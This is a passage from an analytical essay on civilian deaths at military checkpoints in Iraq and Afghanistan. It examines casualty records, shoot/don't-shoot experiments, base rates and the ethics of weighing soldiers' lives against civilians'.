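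The 15 per cent figure also leaves out every decision to hold fire, although at least 94 per cent of the logged incidents ended without a death. It can apply only to the fatal shootings, most of which were probably mistakes. If each mistake killed an average of 1.5 people, there would be as many correct shootings as mistakes only if staff had filed about 330 more correct shootings elsewhere.

### The official total and the leaked total

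In July 2007 Nancy Youssef of McClatchy Newspapers obtained figures from a briefing for General David Petraeus, then the US commander in Iraq. A blog post, *US shot or killed 429 Iraqi civilians in the last year* (2007), quotes her report at length. According to the figures, troops had fired warning shots at civilians in 3,200 incidents over the previous year and killed or wounded 429 people. Al Jazeera later counted 567 in the leaked logs for the same year, 32 per cent more.

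Al Jazeera concluded that the military had understated the harm. That may be true, but for 2005 the briefing document that Macdonald saw implied more deaths than the Bureau found in the logs, about 350 compared with nearly 300. Patchy record-keeping explains discrepancies in both directions better than a consistent effort to hide deaths does. Youssef reported that units rotating through Iraq often used their own tracking systems, and that some soldiers had not reported civilian deaths at all. Both totals are therefore best treated as minimums.

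### The counts from Afghanistan

The UN mission in Afghanistan sorted civilian deaths by the type of operation that caused them. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic compiled the mission's figures for deaths caused by "pro-government forces", which include Afghan troops and police as well as the Americans and their allies.

| Year | All civilian deaths | Air strikes | Searches and night raids | Escalation of force | Escalation of force as share of all |
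|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 828 | 552 | no data | 41 | 5% |
| 2009 | 596 | 359 | 98 | 36 | 6% |
| 2010 | 440 | 171 | 80 | 45 | 10% |
| 2011 | 410 | 187 | 63 | 38 | 9% |
| 2012 | 316 | 126 | 54 | 14 | 4% |
| 2013 | 341 | 118 | 37 | 31 | 9% |
| Total | 2,931 | 1,513 | 332 | 205 | 7% |

Escalation-of-force incidents caused 7 per cent of these deaths. The UN defined such incidents as ones where civilians "do not pay attention to warnings" near a convoy or fail to follow instructions at a checkpoint. This definition attributes the failure to the civilian, although it is often unclear whether the civilian could have noticed or understood the warning.

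These shootings account for a much larger share of the deaths in the coalition's own figures than in the UN's. In the first four months of 2010, they killed 28 of the 90 civilians who died at the hands of American and NATO troops, or 31 per cent, according to Oppel (2010), in *Shootings of Afghans on Rise at Checkpoints*. In the UN's figures for the whole of that year, the share is 10 per cent. The figures cover different periods and forces, but the counting method probably matters too. According to the Afghanistan Analysts Network's *Counting the Dead in Afghanistan*, the coalition counted only what its troops saw. Soldiers at a checkpoint usually see whom they have shot, whereas pilots may never learn who was in a house they bombed. The coalition also kept revising its numbers. Science (2014) compared two releases of the data and found that the number of casualties in 2010 that the coalition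 attributed to its own forces had risen by 15 per cent.

*Tighter Rules Fail to Stem Deaths of Innocent Afghans at Checkpoints* (Oppel, 2010) reports that coalition troops killed at least 30 Afghans and wounded 80 in 95 convoy and checkpoint shootings from June 2009 to March 2010. General Stanley McChrystal, the coalition's commander, said of the people shot that, to his knowledge, "none has ever proven to be a threat". In the longer version of his remarks in Talking Points Memo's *Candor*, he limited this claim to incidents in which troops had hurt someone. He said that none of the vehicles in those incidents had contained a suicide bomb or weapons, and that many had contained families.

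Ninety-five shootings without one attacker is strong evidence that nearly all such shootings in Afghanistan were false alarms, but it does not prove that all of them were. If 3 per cent of the people soldiers shot at had been attackers, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of finding none in 95 shootings. McChrystal's claim also depends on how staff classified a car that exploded under fire.

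Across all types of operation, misidentification was the main cause of civilian casualties in Afghanistan, according to *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), a study by Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis, the US Joint Staff's lessons-learned division. In these cases troops attacked civilians they believed were the enemy, often because they thought they saw hostile intent. The other main cause was collateral damage, in which troops attacked a real enemy and hit civilians nearby. The study gives no percentage, but CNA (2018), a research organisation that works for the US military, attributed about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan to misidentification. In one case, troops mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men.

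Neither study isolates the share due to mistaken judgements of hostile intent. Still, the finding means that more precise weapons could have prevented only part of the harm, because a precise weapon still kills a civilian whom soldiers have mistaken for a fighter. RAND's *Trying to Forestall the Next Civilian Casualty Horror* (2022) argues that the drone strike on Zemari Ahmadi in Kabul repeated an error that assessments in Afghanistan had documented a decade earlier.

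### Gregory's study of 154 reports

For a 2019 article, Thomas Gregory, a political scientist at the University of Auckland, studied what soldiers in Iraq had taken for a threat. He read 154 declassified incident reports that the American Civil Liberties Union had obtained through a freedom of information request. According to Peace Science Digest's *How Feelings Make Military Checkpoints Even More Dangerous for Civilians in Iraq*, civilians died after driving too fast near a checkpoint, drifting into the wrong lane, avoiding eye contact, walking erratically or becoming agitated when soldiers stopped them. Being a man of military age was enough to make soldiers uneasy, particularly in places that had been attacked before.

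In more than three quarters of the incidents, investigators concluded that the soldiers had followed the rules. This meant that the rules allowed the shooting, not that the soldiers had been right about the driver, and some investigators set a low standard. ACLU's *Documents received from the Department of the Army* (2007), a case-by-case summary of the files, describes a patrol that turned a corner in October 2005, saw other American troops firing at a slow car and joined in. Three unarmed people died. The investigator reasoned that if friendly forces were already firing, someone must have identified an enemy. The summary repeatedly notes that investigators took no statements from Iraqi witnesses.

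In *Dangerous feelings*, Gregory argues that feeling guided these decisions as much as the rules did, and that ideas about race and gender shaped the feeling. In his summary, he writes of assumptions that "mark certain bodies as dangerous before they even arrive on the scene". His best evidence is that when investigators asked soldiers for facts, they talked about gut instinct and a tense atmosphere. The soldiers had some reason to do so, since a sense of danger counts in their favour under such a subjective rule, but many of them were probably describing what they really felt.

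The part about race and gender is harder to establish from these files. Nearly everyone who approached a checkpoint was Iraqi, and most drivers were probably men of military age. If such men made up four fifths of drivers, they would make up about four fifths of the dead even if gunners ignored age and sex. Gregory's archive consists of cases that ended badly, so we cannot use it to compare the men in it with similar men whom soldiers let pass. Often the gunner could not see who was in the car. The Bureau counted fifty families among those soldiers shot at.

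Local forces made similar mistakes. Iraqi police shot the disabled pedestrian, and Afghan forces caused most of the escalation-of-force deaths in 2013. So this kind of error doesn't require prejudice against foreigners, though such prejudice could still make it more common. The Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis study found that in Afghanistan, operations with Afghan partners tended to cause fewer civilian casualties than operations by international forces alone. This fits Gregory's view, but it fits equally well with the explanation that international forces didn't know how Afghans normally drive, dress or react.

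The rival explanation is that soldiers had vague rules and very little time. Gaston and the Harvard clinic both put most weight on the breadth of the American rule. Some of the ACLU's cases support the point about time. In May 2006 the driver of an Audi passed an 800-metre queue of traffic and approached a checkpoint at about 60 miles an hour. Troops waved red flags and fired a flare when he was 300 metres away. They then fired a tracer round, shot at his wheels, and fired into the car when it was 75 metres away, killing him. This took about eight seconds. His widow said that he had very poor eyesight and that they were coming home from their son's funeral.

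Lack of time cannot explain other cases. In October 2005 a patrol found a dump truck parked beside a road at night. From 200 metres away, the soldiers shone a spotlight on it, shot out its tyres, fired to one side and then fired into the engine. They heard screaming and found a 22-year-old man, Ali Salem Gaber, who died within minutes. The truck contained nothing suspicious. The soldiers could have waited, but car bombs had recently killed two of their comrades, and they had new orders to err on the side of their own safety. The investigator found no breach of the rules and recommended bullhorns, because a shout may not carry 200 metres.

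An order like that makes fear part of the procedure, so the two explanations overlap. But the Digest's summary of Gregory goes too far in concluding that tighter rules cannot reduce these deaths. In Afghanistan, escalation-of-force deaths fell from 38 in 2011 to 14 in 2012, when the coalition issued new procedures. *Recounting the Dead* (Shortland, Sari and Nader, 2019) also cites an earlier halving of casualties from these incidents after new directives. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the UN did not adjust its figures for the number of troops or operations, and the annual deaths it recorded hardly changed before 2012. Still, soldiers' assumptions about Afghans are unlikely to have changed enough in one year to explain the fall.

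The files best fit a mixture of causes, in which a broad rule left much to soldiers' judgment, and fear and expectation influenced that judgment. The files can't show how much race contributed, because that would require comparing how soldiers treat people of different races who behave in the same way.

### What the records leave out

The largest gap in the counts is harmless traffic. Lozano's unit turned back 15 to 30 vehicles in a single evening in 2005. A year later, the command was counting about ten incidents a day for the whole of Iraq. Units therefore cannot have reported every car they signalled to, let alone every car that passed without trouble. We can't tell from the logs whether the 30 or so deaths in the eight-week count represent one harmless driver in ten thousand or one in a million.

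Some shootings are also missing from the counts. In March 2005 soldiers who were burning rubbish shot at an accelerating car until it stopped, and went back to work without checking on the driver. Another patrol later found him dead. If that patrol had taken a different road, the first unit might never have learned that it had killed someone. The Los Angeles Times' *Close and deadly contact* reported that troops in combat often moved on without knowing whether civilians had died.

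The American logs also seldom covered shootings by Iraqi forces. The number of logged incidents fell from more than 3,500 in 2007 to under 1,600 in 2008, partly because of new rules to protect civilians and partly because Iraqis were taking over the checkpoints. The military's figures for Afghanistan left out shootings by private security guards.

*Calibrating violence* (Gregory, 2022) argues from interviews with coalition officials and declassified documents that the coalition counted Afghan casualties to adjust its use of force, so that it could reach its objectives without losing the population's support. A commander with that aim needs to know how many civilians his troops have hurt, but has little use for a count of cars that drove past safely. Commanders did not set up these counts to measure how accurately soldiers judged people.

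Attackers whom soldiers let through are the hardest group to count. The Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis study offers some indirect evidence. As coalition troops in Afghanistan reduced the harm they did to civilians, the available data showed no apparent rise in their own casualties. If greater restraint had let many more attackers through, those casualties should have risen. But the comparison covers all operations, so the total could hide an increase at checkpoints. And if a bomber passed a checkpoint unnoticed and attacked a market an hour later, he would appear only in a report on the market, with nothing to link him to the soldier who let him through.

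## Experiments on how people decide whether to shoot

Experiments can fill one gap in the field records. Researchers choose which targets are armed, so they can count every error, including each armed man whom people let pass. Most of these studies test students or police officers, and only a few test soldiers. Many use versions of a computer game that the psychologist Joshua Correll and his colleagues built after New York police killed Amadou Diallo, an unarmed man, in 1999. Officers ordered Diallo not to move and fired 41 shots when he reached into his pocket.

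### How the shooting task works

In *The Police Officer's Dilemma* (2002), Correll, Park and colleagues showed students a series of empty parks, station halls and pavements. At an unpredictable moment, a young man appeared, holding either a gun or something harmless, such as a phone, wallet, camera or drinks can. Students pressed one button to shoot and another to hold fire. Half of the men were armed, and both the armed and unarmed groups were half Black and half White.

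In the first experiment, students had 850 milliseconds to respond. They won 10 points for shooting an armed man and 5 for sparing an unarmed one. They lost 20 for shooting an unarmed man and 40 for sparing an armed one. The researchers wanted the scoring to imitate a police officer's incentives, and noted that it favours shooting. Someone who always shot would lose 5 points a turn on average, while someone who never shot would lose 17.5. The number of unarmed men people shoot in this game therefore depends partly on the scoring.

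A raw error count also mixes up how well people tell guns from phones and how ready they are to fire. Psychologists separate the two with signal detection theory. It assumes that each man makes some impression of threat, that armed men make a stronger one on average, and that people shoot when the impression passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how far apart the armed and unarmed groups are. Bias, written c, measures where the threshold lies. If H is the share of armed men a person shoots and F is the share of unarmed men, then

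d′ = z(H) − z(F)  and  c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations of the normal curve. A d′ of 0 is guessing and 3 is close to perfect. A negative c means a readiness to shoot.

Suppose a player shoots 84 per cent of the armed men and 16 per cent of the unarmed men. Her d′ is 2 and her c is 0. If she lowers her threshold by half a standard deviation, she will shoot 93 per cent of the armed men and 31 per cent of the unarmed men. The number of armed men she fails to shoot falls by more than half, while the number of unarmed men she shoots almost doubles. Her d′ is still 2 because she is no better at telling armed men from unarmed men.

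Sensitivity seems to fall sharply when people have less time to decide. Correll and colleagues cut the time limit by about a fifth of a second, to 630 milliseconds, in their second experiment. Errors rose from about 4 per cent of turns to about 12 per cent, and sensitivity fell from 3.3 to 2.5. They also changed the pay and the penalty for slowness, so the shorter limit may not explain all of the difference.

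### Race in the laboratory

In that faster version, 39 students shot 16 per cent of the unarmed Black men and 12 per cent of the unarmed White men. They failed to shoot 7 per cent of the armed Black men and 12 per cent of the armed White men. Their sensitivity was the same for both groups, but their threshold for shooting was lower for Black men (c = −0.24) than for White men (c = 0.03). In a later experiment, students' awareness of the stereotype of Black people as violent predicted the size of the effect, but their personal prejudice did not. Black and White members of the public showed the effect equally.

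The difference in false alarms for unarmed men was statistically significant only when the researchers left out six pictures that had confused many players, including one in which a stripe on a man's shorts could pass for a gun.

Later work has confirmed some of this. Yara Mekawi and Konrad Bresin combined 42 studies, and Mekawi said in an interview carried by KBIA (2015) that people were quicker to shoot armed Black men than armed White men and more willing to shoot Black men in general. According to Pacific Standard's *Many Are Quicker to Shoot If the Target Is Black*, both effects were consistent across studies, but researchers did not agree on what caused them. The claim that people shoot unarmed Black men more often than unarmed White men is less certain. *Pulling away from the trigger* reports a large experiment with a similar method in which race made a difference only for armed men.

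Results for police officers conflict even more. James, James and Vila (2016) tested officers in a realistic simulator and found the opposite bias, with officers more reluctant to shoot Black suspects. They also cite an analysis of real shootings in Philadelphia, which found that mistaken perception, such as taking a phone for a gun, explained a larger share of the shootings of unarmed Black people than of other unarmed people. The newest large study used Arab faces, which makes it more relevant to Iraq. Stelter, Essien and colleagues (2026), in *Police officers' prejudice and distrust towards racialized groups*, gave the game to 208 German police officers and 237 civilians. Both groups were biased against Arab men to about the same degree.

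A person's score on the shooting task is weak evidence about that person. Laukenmann and Calanchini (2025), in *Towards a Process-level Understanding of Correspondence among Indirect Measures of Racial Threat*, note that the task often agrees poorly with two other well-known tests of racial stereotypes. An army therefore could not rely on it much to screen out biased gunners.

The experiments make it more plausible that the assumptions soldiers held about men of military age, which Gregory found in the Iraq files, affected whom they shot. But where nearly all drivers belong to the stereotyped group, a stereotype would make soldiers readier to shoot any driver, and this is much harder to distinguish from the effect of ordinary fear of car bombs.

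### Police officers compared with civilians

Police officers tend to do better than untrained people. *Across the Thin Blue Line* (Correll, Park and colleagues, 2007) compared 124 officers from Denver and 113 from elsewhere in the US with 127 Denver residents recruited at vehicle-licensing offices. Average sensitivity was about 3.5 for the officers and 3.2 for the residents. With a neutral threshold, officers would get 4 per cent of decisions wrong and residents 5.5 per cent.

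The residents set a lower threshold for shooting Black men than White men. The national group of officers did not, and the Denver officers fell in between, although the statistical evidence that the three groups' thresholds differed was weak. All three groups were equally biased in speed. They took around 10 milliseconds longer to shoot an armed White man than an armed Black man, and the delay was slightly larger when they had to decide not to shoot an unarmed Black man rather than an unarmed White man. Correll and colleagues suggest that training helps officers override the stereotype before they act, though the stereotype still slows them down.

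Johnson, Cesario and Pleskac, in *How Prior Information and Police Experience Impact Decisions to Shoot* (2018), again found that officers were more accurate than students, erring on 15 per cent of turns compared with 21 per cent. British firearms officers were also consistently faster than novices in a virtual-reality test reported in *Oscillatory Neural Correlates of Police Firearms Decision-Making in Virtual Reality*. These results do not prove that training is the cause, because people who choose police work and stay in it may differ from students to begin with.

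### What people expect to see

Information received before an encounter has some of the largest effects in this research. In *Dispatch Priming and the Police Decision to Use Deadly Force* (Taylor, 2019), 306 serving officers with laser guns heard a recorded radio call about a possible trespasser, then faced a man on a large screen who quickly drew a phone from his pocket. According to a university summary of the study, *Police shootings linked to inaccurate dispatch information* (2020), 28 per cent of officers who had heard only the original call shot him. That rose to 62 per cent when the dispatcher had added that he "appeared to be holding a gun", and fell to 6 per cent when the dispatcher had instead added that he seemed to be talking on a phone.

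Paul Taylor, the criminologist who ran the experiment, attributes this to confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new evidence to fit what one already believes. That is probably part of the explanation, but it is also reasonable to be readier to fire after a report of a gun, because such reports are often true. Taylor points out that the correct update cut mistaken shootings to about a fifth of the number without any update, so the officers were not simply playing safe. If the army's account is right, the Israeli commander near Rafah was in the same position as the officers who heard the false update, because he already believed that the first ambulance belonged to Hamas.

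Johnson and colleagues varied what players expected together with how often the men were armed. Before each picture, players read a message giving the man's race, and on half of the turns it also described him as armed. Three quarters of the men described as armed had guns, compared with one quarter of the others. In a separate experiment without messages, they changed the points so that either shooting or holding fire earned more.

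| People tested | Condition | Unarmed men shot | Armed men not shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Message says "armed" | 29% | 19% |
| Students | Message gives race only | 19% | 33% |
| Police officers | Message says "armed" | 22% | 15% |
| Police officers | Message gives race only | 13% | 25% |
| Students | Points favour shooting | 39% | 19% |
| Students | Points favour holding fire | 21% | 40% |

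In each pair of rows, people made fewer errors of one kind and more of the other. These averages give the officers a sensitivity of about 1.8 with either message, but a threshold that fell from 0.22 to −0.14 when they read that the man was armed. They became more willing to shoot but no better at recognising a gun. This adjustment was sensible given the true odds in the game, but it made the officers more likely to shoot unarmed men who had been wrongly described as armed.

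The researchers used a model of both response speed and errors to study how the message worked. In this model, a person starts somewhere between "shoot" and "don't shoot", gathers noisy evidence for each option, and responds when the evidence reaches a boundary. The word "armed" moved the starting point slightly away from "shoot", which the researchers had not predicted. It also had a strong effect on how people gathered evidence. They gathered support for "shoot" faster when the man had a gun, and support for "don't shoot" more slowly when he had a phone. If the model is right, a false warning changes how people interpret the object. Reminding soldiers to keep an open mind might then do little, because the error would arise while they were looking at the object.

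Students who received no information showed the usual racial bias, but it disappeared when they read the man's race in a message two seconds in advance, whether or not they also read that he was armed. This result comes from one research team, and other teams need to repeat it before anyone relies on it.

When only a quarter of the men had guns, officers more often failed to shoot armed men and less often shot harmless ones. At a real checkpoint attackers are far rarer than one in four, so soldiers who adjusted to the true odds would hardly ever fire. But soldiers learn the odds from briefings and the deaths of friends, rather than from thousands of quick trials with feedback. A briefing about car bombs in effect labels every driver as armed, which is nearly always wrong. How far soldiers should adjust depends on the harm each kind of error does, as well as on the odds.

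### Stress, fatigue and mental load

*Emotional, physiological, biochemical, and behavioral responses to acute stress and uncertainty* (Cantelon, Navarro and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the few experiments with soldiers. The researchers put 79 male US soldiers in a virtual-reality room where armed figures walked towards them in friendly or enemy camouflage. Some figures wore a blend of the two patterns to make them ambiguous. On one day a belt gave the soldiers an electric shock for every mistake, and on another it only vibrated.

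The soldiers shot 11 or 12 per cent of the friendly figures when the camouflage was clear, and 27 to 29 per cent when it was blended. Blended camouflage made the figures harder to tell apart, and the soldiers also lowered their threshold for shooting, so they shot more often when unsure. The threat of a shock made no measurable difference to either kind of error.

The experiment did not replicate the earlier finding that people under threat of shock shot more friendly targets. The belt may not have frightened the soldiers much. Their hearts beat slightly faster than on the vibration day, but their reported anxiety and levels of cortisol, a stress hormone, were no different. The results are also noisy because each soldier made only 15 shooting decisions a day. On the vibration day, for example, soldiers hit 64 per cent of the clearly marked enemies and 81 per cent of the ambiguous ones, which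 is hard to explain except by chance or a shift in their threshold for shooting. The finding about doubt looks sounder because the effect was large and appeared on both days.

Li and Cui (2026), in *Cognitive decision-making in police use of force*, reviewed 15 studies that tracked where people looked while deciding whether to shoot. They concluded that stress may make people expect a threat and make their gaze less steady. They also describe a failure in which officers shoot before seeing what is in the suspect's hand. Many of the studies were small, and one had only seven participants.

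Tiredness has a clearer effect, though the evidence is limited. *Prior Mental Fatigue Impairs Marksmanship Decision Performance* reports a live-fire experiment in which soldiers shot at pop-up targets after either a long, tedious computer task or a 49-minute documentary about trains. They made worse decisions about what to shoot after the computer task. Distraction can also undo the benefit of practice. In an experiment from Correll's group, practice on the shooting game reduced racial bias, but the benefit vanished when players had to do a second mental task at the same time (CU Boulder, 2021). A gunner who is also listening to a radio and watching a crowd can rarely give his full attention to the decision to shoot.

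### Failing to stop

Some people who shoot a civilian may have recognised the mistake too late to stop. Adam Biggs, a psychologist who later joined the US Navy, tested this idea with Matthew Cain and Stephen Mitroff. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Firearm Shooting Errors Could Be Reduced Through Cognitive Training*, 88 people played a Nintendo shooting game in which they had to clear rooms of gunmen without hitting unarmed civilians. They also did a stop-signal task, in which they sometimes had to cancel a response they had already started.

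*Cognitive Training Can Reduce Civilian Casualties in a Simulated Shooting Environment* (Biggs, Cain and Mitroff, 2015) found that the participants who were worst at cancelling a response shot the most civilians. Its abstract contrasts this "itchy brain" with an itchy trigger finger, which did not predict civilian casualties. The researchers then gave 57 of the participants three one-hour training sessions. Those who practised stopping shot fewer civilians afterwards, while those who practised visual search did not improve. Because both groups had trained, the gain was probably not a placebo effect. The final test was on the last day of the study, so it can't show how long the benefit lasted.

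The link between stopping and civilian casualties has held up in more realistic settings. In *The role of inhibitory control in shoot/don't-shoot decisions*, Biggs and Pettijohn (2022) used existing military training scenarios with realistic weapons. Stopping ability predicted unintended casualties better than speed of response did, while speed better predicted how many rounds people fired. In *Can cognitive training improve shoot/don't-shoot performance?*, Hamilton, Lambert and colleagues (2019) trained police officers, tested them with live ammunition, and also reported an improvement. Biggs was an author of all three papers, so this is less independent support than it appears.

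Other researchers have trained people where to look. In *Shoot or Don't Shoot?*, police cadets who practised controlling their gaze made better decisions in live-fire video scenarios than cadets with traditional training, who improved only at hitting a static target quickly. In the studies that Li and Cui reviewed, however, such training made experienced officers faster and more efficient in their gaze but did little to improve the accuracy of their decisions. Gaze training may therefore help new recruits most.

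Practice in stopping could plausibly help at the step in the escalation sequence where a soldier looks again before shooting, but it would not help a gunner who looks again and still believes the driver is a bomber.

### From the laboratory to the checkpoint

In nearly all these tasks, the picture shows the correct answer. The man is holding a gun or a phone, and a player with another second to look would usually get it right. Even the blended camouflage always contained slightly more of one pattern than the other. A driver's intent is never visible in that way, so soldiers' sensitivity to it is probably well below the 2.5 to 3.5 that Correll's players achieved with guns. For the same reason, no error rate from these games can be used as the error rate at a checkpoint.

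The games also simplify the soldier's decision. Biggs, in *Applying inhibitory control theories to shoot/don't-shoot decisions*, warns that simple laboratory tasks rely on several assumptions about the use of force. In Correll's game, for example, every armed man is an enemy and shooting him is always correct, but a soldier in Iraq had to work out who was hostile, because an armed man could be a policeman or a householder. Players have less than a second to press one of two buttons, whereas a soldier may have several seconds to shout, signal, take cover or call someone.

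The direction of an effect is more likely than its size to carry over from experiments to the field. There is no obvious reason why a false report would mislead officers in a simulator but not soldiers on a road. The shift towards shooting when the camouflage was unclear is worrying because it may also occur in the field.

The difference in stakes between an experiment and a real encounter is hard to correct for. The cadets in *Shoot or Don't Shoot?* behaved more cautiously with live ammunition than they usually did with training weapons, even though they were firing at a video. A soldier at a checkpoint may be more cautious still because he could kill a family, or quicker to fire because he could die himself. Experiments can't measure which fear is stronger because their participants face neither danger.

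## Base rates and the cost of each kind of error

Half of the men in Correll's shooting game were armed. Hardly anyone on a real road is, and that difference alone means that even a very good judge of drivers can be wrong almost every time he calls one a threat.

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, explains why. Start with the odds that a vehicle is hostile before anyone has looked at it closely. Then multiply by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more often a sign appears among attackers than among harmless drivers. The result is the odds that a vehicle showing the sign is hostile:

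odds after the sign = odds before the sign × likelihood ratio

Suppose, for illustration, that 1 vehicle in 10,000 is an attacker, and that a gunner or a piece of software flags 99 per cent of attackers and 1 per cent of harmless vehicles, a likelihood ratio of 99. Out of a million vehicles, the gunner or software would flag 99 of the 100 attackers and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless vehicles. Just under 1 per cent of the 10,098 flagged vehicles would be attackers.

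If the same judge works in a street where 1 vehicle in 100 is an attacker, a million vehicles will include 10,000 attackers. The judge will flag 9,900 of them, along with 9,900 of the 990,000 harmless vehicles, so half of the flagged vehicles will be attackers. If a soldier moves from this street to the first one and keeps the same habits, the share of the vehicles he flags that are attackers will fall from half to about 1 in 100, although his eyesight and judgement are as good as ever.

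Real judges are probably worse than this hypothetical one, whose sensitivity (d′) would be about 4.7, well above that of the police officers in Correll's game.

Engineers who build alarms for computer networks face the same problem, because very few users are hackers. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the false alarm rate limits such a system, rather than its ability to spot break-ins. Ignoring the alarms would make the system useless. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* instead proposes rules for waiting before acting on them. A gunner who waits can use the time for a second test, such as a warning, but the car keeps getting closer.

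### Which rate applies to this car

The base rate in these examples is given, but a real gunner has to estimate it, and the same car belongs to many groups with different rates. Statisticians call this the reference-class problem.

Baghdad in early 2005 shows how large the differences can be. Insurgents made 3,306 attacks in the city between 1 November 2004 and 12 March 2005, according to blacked-out passages of the American report on the Calipari shooting (The Register, 2005). Of these, 2,400 were against coalition forces, or about 18 a day. Suppose that Baghdad's drivers made a million trips a day and that 1 trip in 50 passed a roadblock or convoy. (Both figures are invented.) If every attack on the coalition had come from an approaching car, the rate would be about 1 in 55,000 for all trips but 1 in 1,100 for trips that passed soldiers. If only 1 in 20 of those attacks had come from a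 car, the rates would be about 1 in 1.1 million and 1 in 22,000.

The road and the hour matter too. The airport road's reputation among soldiers as the deadliest in Iraq reflected every kind of attack, including bombs buried beside the road, which had nothing to do with a driver on the slip road. Few people drive late under a curfew, so even a small number of attackers can be a larger share of the traffic. Time spent in one place may also matter. According to *Verbale Calipari* (2005), an Italian blog's copy of the Army's report, the company commander worried that staying in a fixed position for more than 15 minutes left his men open to attack. They had been there for about 80 minutes when the Corolla appeared.

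A narrower group describes the car better but contains fewer past cases. Nobody had records of cars on that slip road at ten to nine on a wet evening, except for the 15 to 30 that Lozano's unit had just turned back. Thirty harmless cars in a row would be almost certain if 1 car in 10,000 were hostile, and would still happen about three times in four if 1 in 100 were. Lozano could therefore learn almost nothing from the evening's traffic about which rate was closer to the truth.

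The likelihood ratio also varies by place. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, notes that a man digging beside a road at night may be farming while it is cool. Where many farmers do this, digging at night is weak evidence of hostile intent. A soldier who learned to fear it in a district where nobody farms at night will overreact in a district where the practice is common.

### Lookout reports and recent attacks

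Earlier on the day of the Calipari shooting, the company commander received two radio reports of possible car bombs, one in a black car and one in a white car. He passed them on, and the platoon leader told the soldiers.

A gunner could not have learned much from those colours. If half of the cars in Baghdad were black or white, then knowing for certain that the next bomber would drive one of them would only double the chance that any given black or white car was his, from, say, 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. But a gunner who has heard "white car" on the radio and then sees one coming may well feel that he has found the bomber.

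The more useful part of such a report is the warning that someone may be planning an attack. Its value depends on how often such reports arrive and how often they are right. If soldiers hear one every few months and it usually proves true, they have good reason to be alarmed. If they hear one on every patrol, the usual rate of attacks is already the rate for days with a report, so they learn little from another one except the colour. Two reports in one shift suggest that they were not rare.

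An attack two days earlier can distort judgement in a similar way. Bombings often come in clusters, so some extra caution is justified. Suppose the rate triples for a week after a bombing, from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000. The chance that a flagged vehicle is an attacker rises from about 1 per cent to about 3 per cent. Fear can easily grow by more than that, because people tend to judge an event likely when they can vividly remember one like it. Peace Science Digest, summarising Gregory's study of the Iraq files, lists previous encounters among the influences on soldiers' sense of threat, and notes that soldiers rarely get to assess threats calmly.

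In the case of Ali Salem Gaber's parked truck, the recent deaths of two comrades may have slightly raised the true odds of an attack. By contrast, the soldiers' new orders required them to act on a smaller chance of attack.

### How likely an attack must be before firing

How small a chance is enough depends on what each error costs. Let p be the probability that the driver is an attacker, Lf the loss from killing harmless people and Lm the loss from a missed attack. If the soldiers fire, their expected loss is (1 − p) × Lf, because firing is a mistake only when the driver is harmless. If they hold fire, it is p × Lm. Firing has the lower expected loss when

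(1 − p) × Lf < p × Lm, which is the same as p > Lf / (Lf + Lm).

If every life counts equally and a bomb would kill ten soldiers, the threshold for firing at a car with one person in it is 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent. With four people in the car, it is 4 in 14, or about 29 per cent. A gunner who sees passengers therefore needs stronger evidence before he fires. The passengers also make an attack less likely, because suicide bombers in Iraq nearly always drove alone.

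On the street where 1 vehicle in 10,000 is an attacker, a flagged vehicle falls far below both thresholds. For every million vehicles, soldiers who fired at every flagged car there would kill 9,999 harmless drivers, and any passengers, to save 990 soldiers. On the street where the rate is 1 in 100, a flagged vehicle is above both thresholds. With the invented traffic figures for Baghdad, the choice of reference class could decide whether a flagged car reaches a threshold. At a rate of 1 in 1,100, a flagged car has about an 8 per cent chance of being an attacker, just short of the 1 in 11 needed for a lone driver. At 1 in 1.1 million, the chance is below 1 in 10,000.

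This simple version assumes that shooting always stops the bomb. If it works only half the time, firing saves five soldiers on average and the threshold for a lone driver rises to 1 in 6. It also assumes that the soldiers have no other option. If they could get behind a concrete wall, so that the bomb would kill two of them instead of ten, the threshold would rise to 1 in 3. Better protection for soldiers therefore protects drivers too, if the soldiers trust it enough to wait.

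McChrystal's remarks on Afghanistan offer a rough check on what soldiers did. If every one of the 95 convoy and checkpoint shootings there had met the 1 in 11 standard, about nine of the people shot at should have been attackers, and the chance of finding none would have been less than 1 in 8,000. Either the soldiers greatly overestimated the danger or they used a much lower threshold.

The gap narrows once we account for how many people the shootings killed. At least 30 Afghans died, about one for every three false alarms, and others were injured. Counting only deaths lowers the threshold to about 3 per cent, and the 95 shootings don't quite rule out a rate that high. But gunfire that often fails to kill the driver will also often fail to stop a bomber, which raises the threshold again. So even on generous assumptions, troops seem to have fired too readily if every life counts equally.

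### Whether soldiers' lives count for more

Some people would reject the premise that every life counts equally. The threshold for a lone driver, 1 in 11 with equal weights, falls to 1 in 21 if a soldier's life counts double and rises to 1 in 6 if the driver's does.

The Israeli philosopher Asa Kasher and the Israeli general Amos Yadlin gave the best-known argument for putting soldiers' safety ahead of foreign civilians'. They hold that a state must first protect its own civilians and others under its effective control, then its soldiers, and only then foreign civilians outside its control, according to Bohrer and Osiel's *Proportionality in Military Force at War's Multiple Levels*. They argue that a soldier is a citizen in uniform, so the state needs a compelling reason to risk his life. Kasher imagines a soldier asking why his state prefers an enemy citizen to him, when it was the terrorist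 who put that citizen in danger.

The philosophers Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer replied that this erodes the distinction between soldiers and civilians on which the laws of war depend. They argued that soldiers train to injure others and to protect themselves, so they should not pass their risk on to people who can do neither. Armies should fight "with the same care as if your citizens were the noncombatants". *Three Problems with the “As-If” Thesis of Proportionality* (2014) quotes this guideline in order to dispute it. Margalit and Walzer tested the guideline with a story in which Hezbollah seizes an Israeli kibbutz. They held that Israel should accept no more harm to foreign bystanders than it would if the bystanders were its own citizens.

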